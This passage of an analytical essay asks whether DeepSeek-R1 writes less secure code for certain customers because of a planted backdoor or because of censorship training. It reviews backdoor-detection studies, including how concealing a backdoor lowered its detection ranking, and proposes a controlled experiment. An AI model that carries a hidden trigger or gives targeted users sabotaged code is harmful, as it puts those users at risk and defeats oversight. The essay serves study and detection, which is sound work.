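The nearest published exercise is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only send prompts to the model, without access to its weights or training data, and failed. This is encouraging, but the teams were looking for a goal that the researchers had planted, so they didn't have to decide whether anyone had intended it.

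Haselhorst and colleagues also tested their method on models whose behavior had a known cause. It detected all eight backdoors, including four made by other researchers. The triggers stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations on their main measure, compared with 5.0 for political topics in Qwen2.5. This might suggest that very strong signals indicate a planted backdoor and weak ones indicate censorship.

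The weakest backdoor in the study gives reason to doubt such a rule. It made the model favour left-wing economic policies only when a user who claimed to work for the federal government asked for a policy position. It scored 7.0 on the main measure and 4.8 on a second one, where Qwen2.5's political topics scored 4.3. So a planted behaviour that depends on a government customer, as the alleged sabotage would, looked much like ordinary censorship.

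A saboteur might also try to hide a backdoor from this kind of test. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with a backdoor that made a model quote Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. In one version, the strongest concealment lowered the relevant prompts to 86th place out of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They conclude that hiding a backdoor makes it work badly.

A backdoor that fired in about 10% of programs would be enough to produce the whole Tibetan gap, so a well-hidden backdoor might also have only a weak effect. The evidence for this comes from a single backdoor unrelated to programming, but it makes the gap's small size weaker evidence against a planted backdoor.

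Other tools look for a recurring flaw, as CodeScan does, or for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then reconstructs the trigger from them. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger but works only if the model has memorised the examples. They found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

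None of this work closely matches the case of DeepSeek-R1. The suspect models in the activation-matching study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model or a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its weights for each token), whereas R1 is both. The exercises also mostly use obvious behaviours. To be realistic, the three practice models should differ between customers by only about ten percentage points.

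### Documents and witnesses

Even fully understanding how R1 works internally would leave the developer's intent uncertain. The weights result from training, and a developer could have different reasons for doing the same training. Suppose an investigator found a thousand examples of insecure code for Tibetan customers in DeepSeek's training data. A saboteur might have written them, but an employee might also have collected them from the internet without checking them, or an older model with the same problem might have generated them.

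To choose between these possibilities, the investigator would need to know why the examples were there. Several kinds of evidence could help:

- **Training data** could show whether flawed code appears with the triggers more often than elsewhere, and who added it.
- **Reward rules**, which determine what scores well in reinforcement learning, could show whether insecure code for certain customers earned a higher score.
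- **Internal messages** could contain an instruction to plant flaws, or surprise at discovering them.
- **Testimony** from engineers could explain decisions that nobody wrote down.

A reward rule that favoured insecure code for Falun Gong would be almost conclusive evidence of sabotage, because it's hard to think of an innocent reason for one. Training data alone would be weaker evidence. Internal messages might also show something between sabotage and innocence, such as that staff found the gap in testing before release and a manager decided to ignore it.

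None of the three companies has published evidence of this kind, but little can be concluded from that, because nobody outside DeepSeek or Alibaba has had the access needed to look for it. Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data to the authorities, so some relevant records probably exist, but they are held by the government that critics suspect.

It is also easier to prove sabotage with documents than to rule it out. If DeepSeek published training data with no sign of sabotage, sceptics could reply that it had left out the incriminating part. Retraining V3-Base on the published data would partly address this. If the new model had the same security gap as R1, hidden examples wouldn't be needed to explain the gap. Testimony can't easily rule out sabotage either, because an honest engineer may not know what a colleague did.

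### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The most informative experiment outsiders could run today would be to repeat Hirundo's alteration with the missing controls. Qwen3-Coder-30B is a good subject because it is small, public and already shows a gap.

1. **Prepare four versions of the model.** Leave one unchanged. Remove political refusals from the second without changing its opinions. Train the third on accurate, neutral material about Beijing's opponents without changing its refusals. Give the fourth the same amount of training on an unrelated topic, such as football.
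2. **Check the alterations.** The second version should accept requests from Falun Gong but still repeat official views. The third should do the reverse.
3. **Choose five customers in advance:** an American defence contractor, a Chinese one, a Hong Kong democracy group, a football fan club and a business run by the Amish. The last is unusual but not politically sensitive in China.
4. **Choose 30 web applications without looking at their gaps,** and have each version write each one 25 times for each customer. This makes 750 programs per customer and 15,000 in total, about six times as many as Hirundo made for its main comparisons. It gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting that a ten-point gap has closed.
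5. **Run and attack every program.** Record refusals, programs that don't work and successful attacks separately.
6. **Repeat the process on practice models.** These should include one with planted flaws, one with censorship training, one with hostile training and one left alone, and the team analysing the results shouldn't know which is which.

The relevant gaps are between the two defence contractors, and between the Hong Kong group and the fan club. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

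| Explanation | Unchanged model | Refusals removed | Political views changed | Unrelated training | Code for the Amish business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No gap | No gap | No gap | No gap | Normal |
| Deliberate planting | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Normal |
| Side effect of refusal training | Gap | Gap closes | Gap | Gap | Normal |
| Emergent misalignment | Gap | Gap | Gap closes | Gap | Normal |
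| Capability loss | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Worse, with more programs that don't work |

The prediction for planting is the least certain, because new material about Hong Kong could disturb a backdoor that responds to Hong Kong. The planted backdoor would then look like emergent misalignment. Tests on the practice model with planted flaws would show how often this happens. If unrelated training also closed the gap, Hirundo's result would no longer be evidence that the gap comes from political training.
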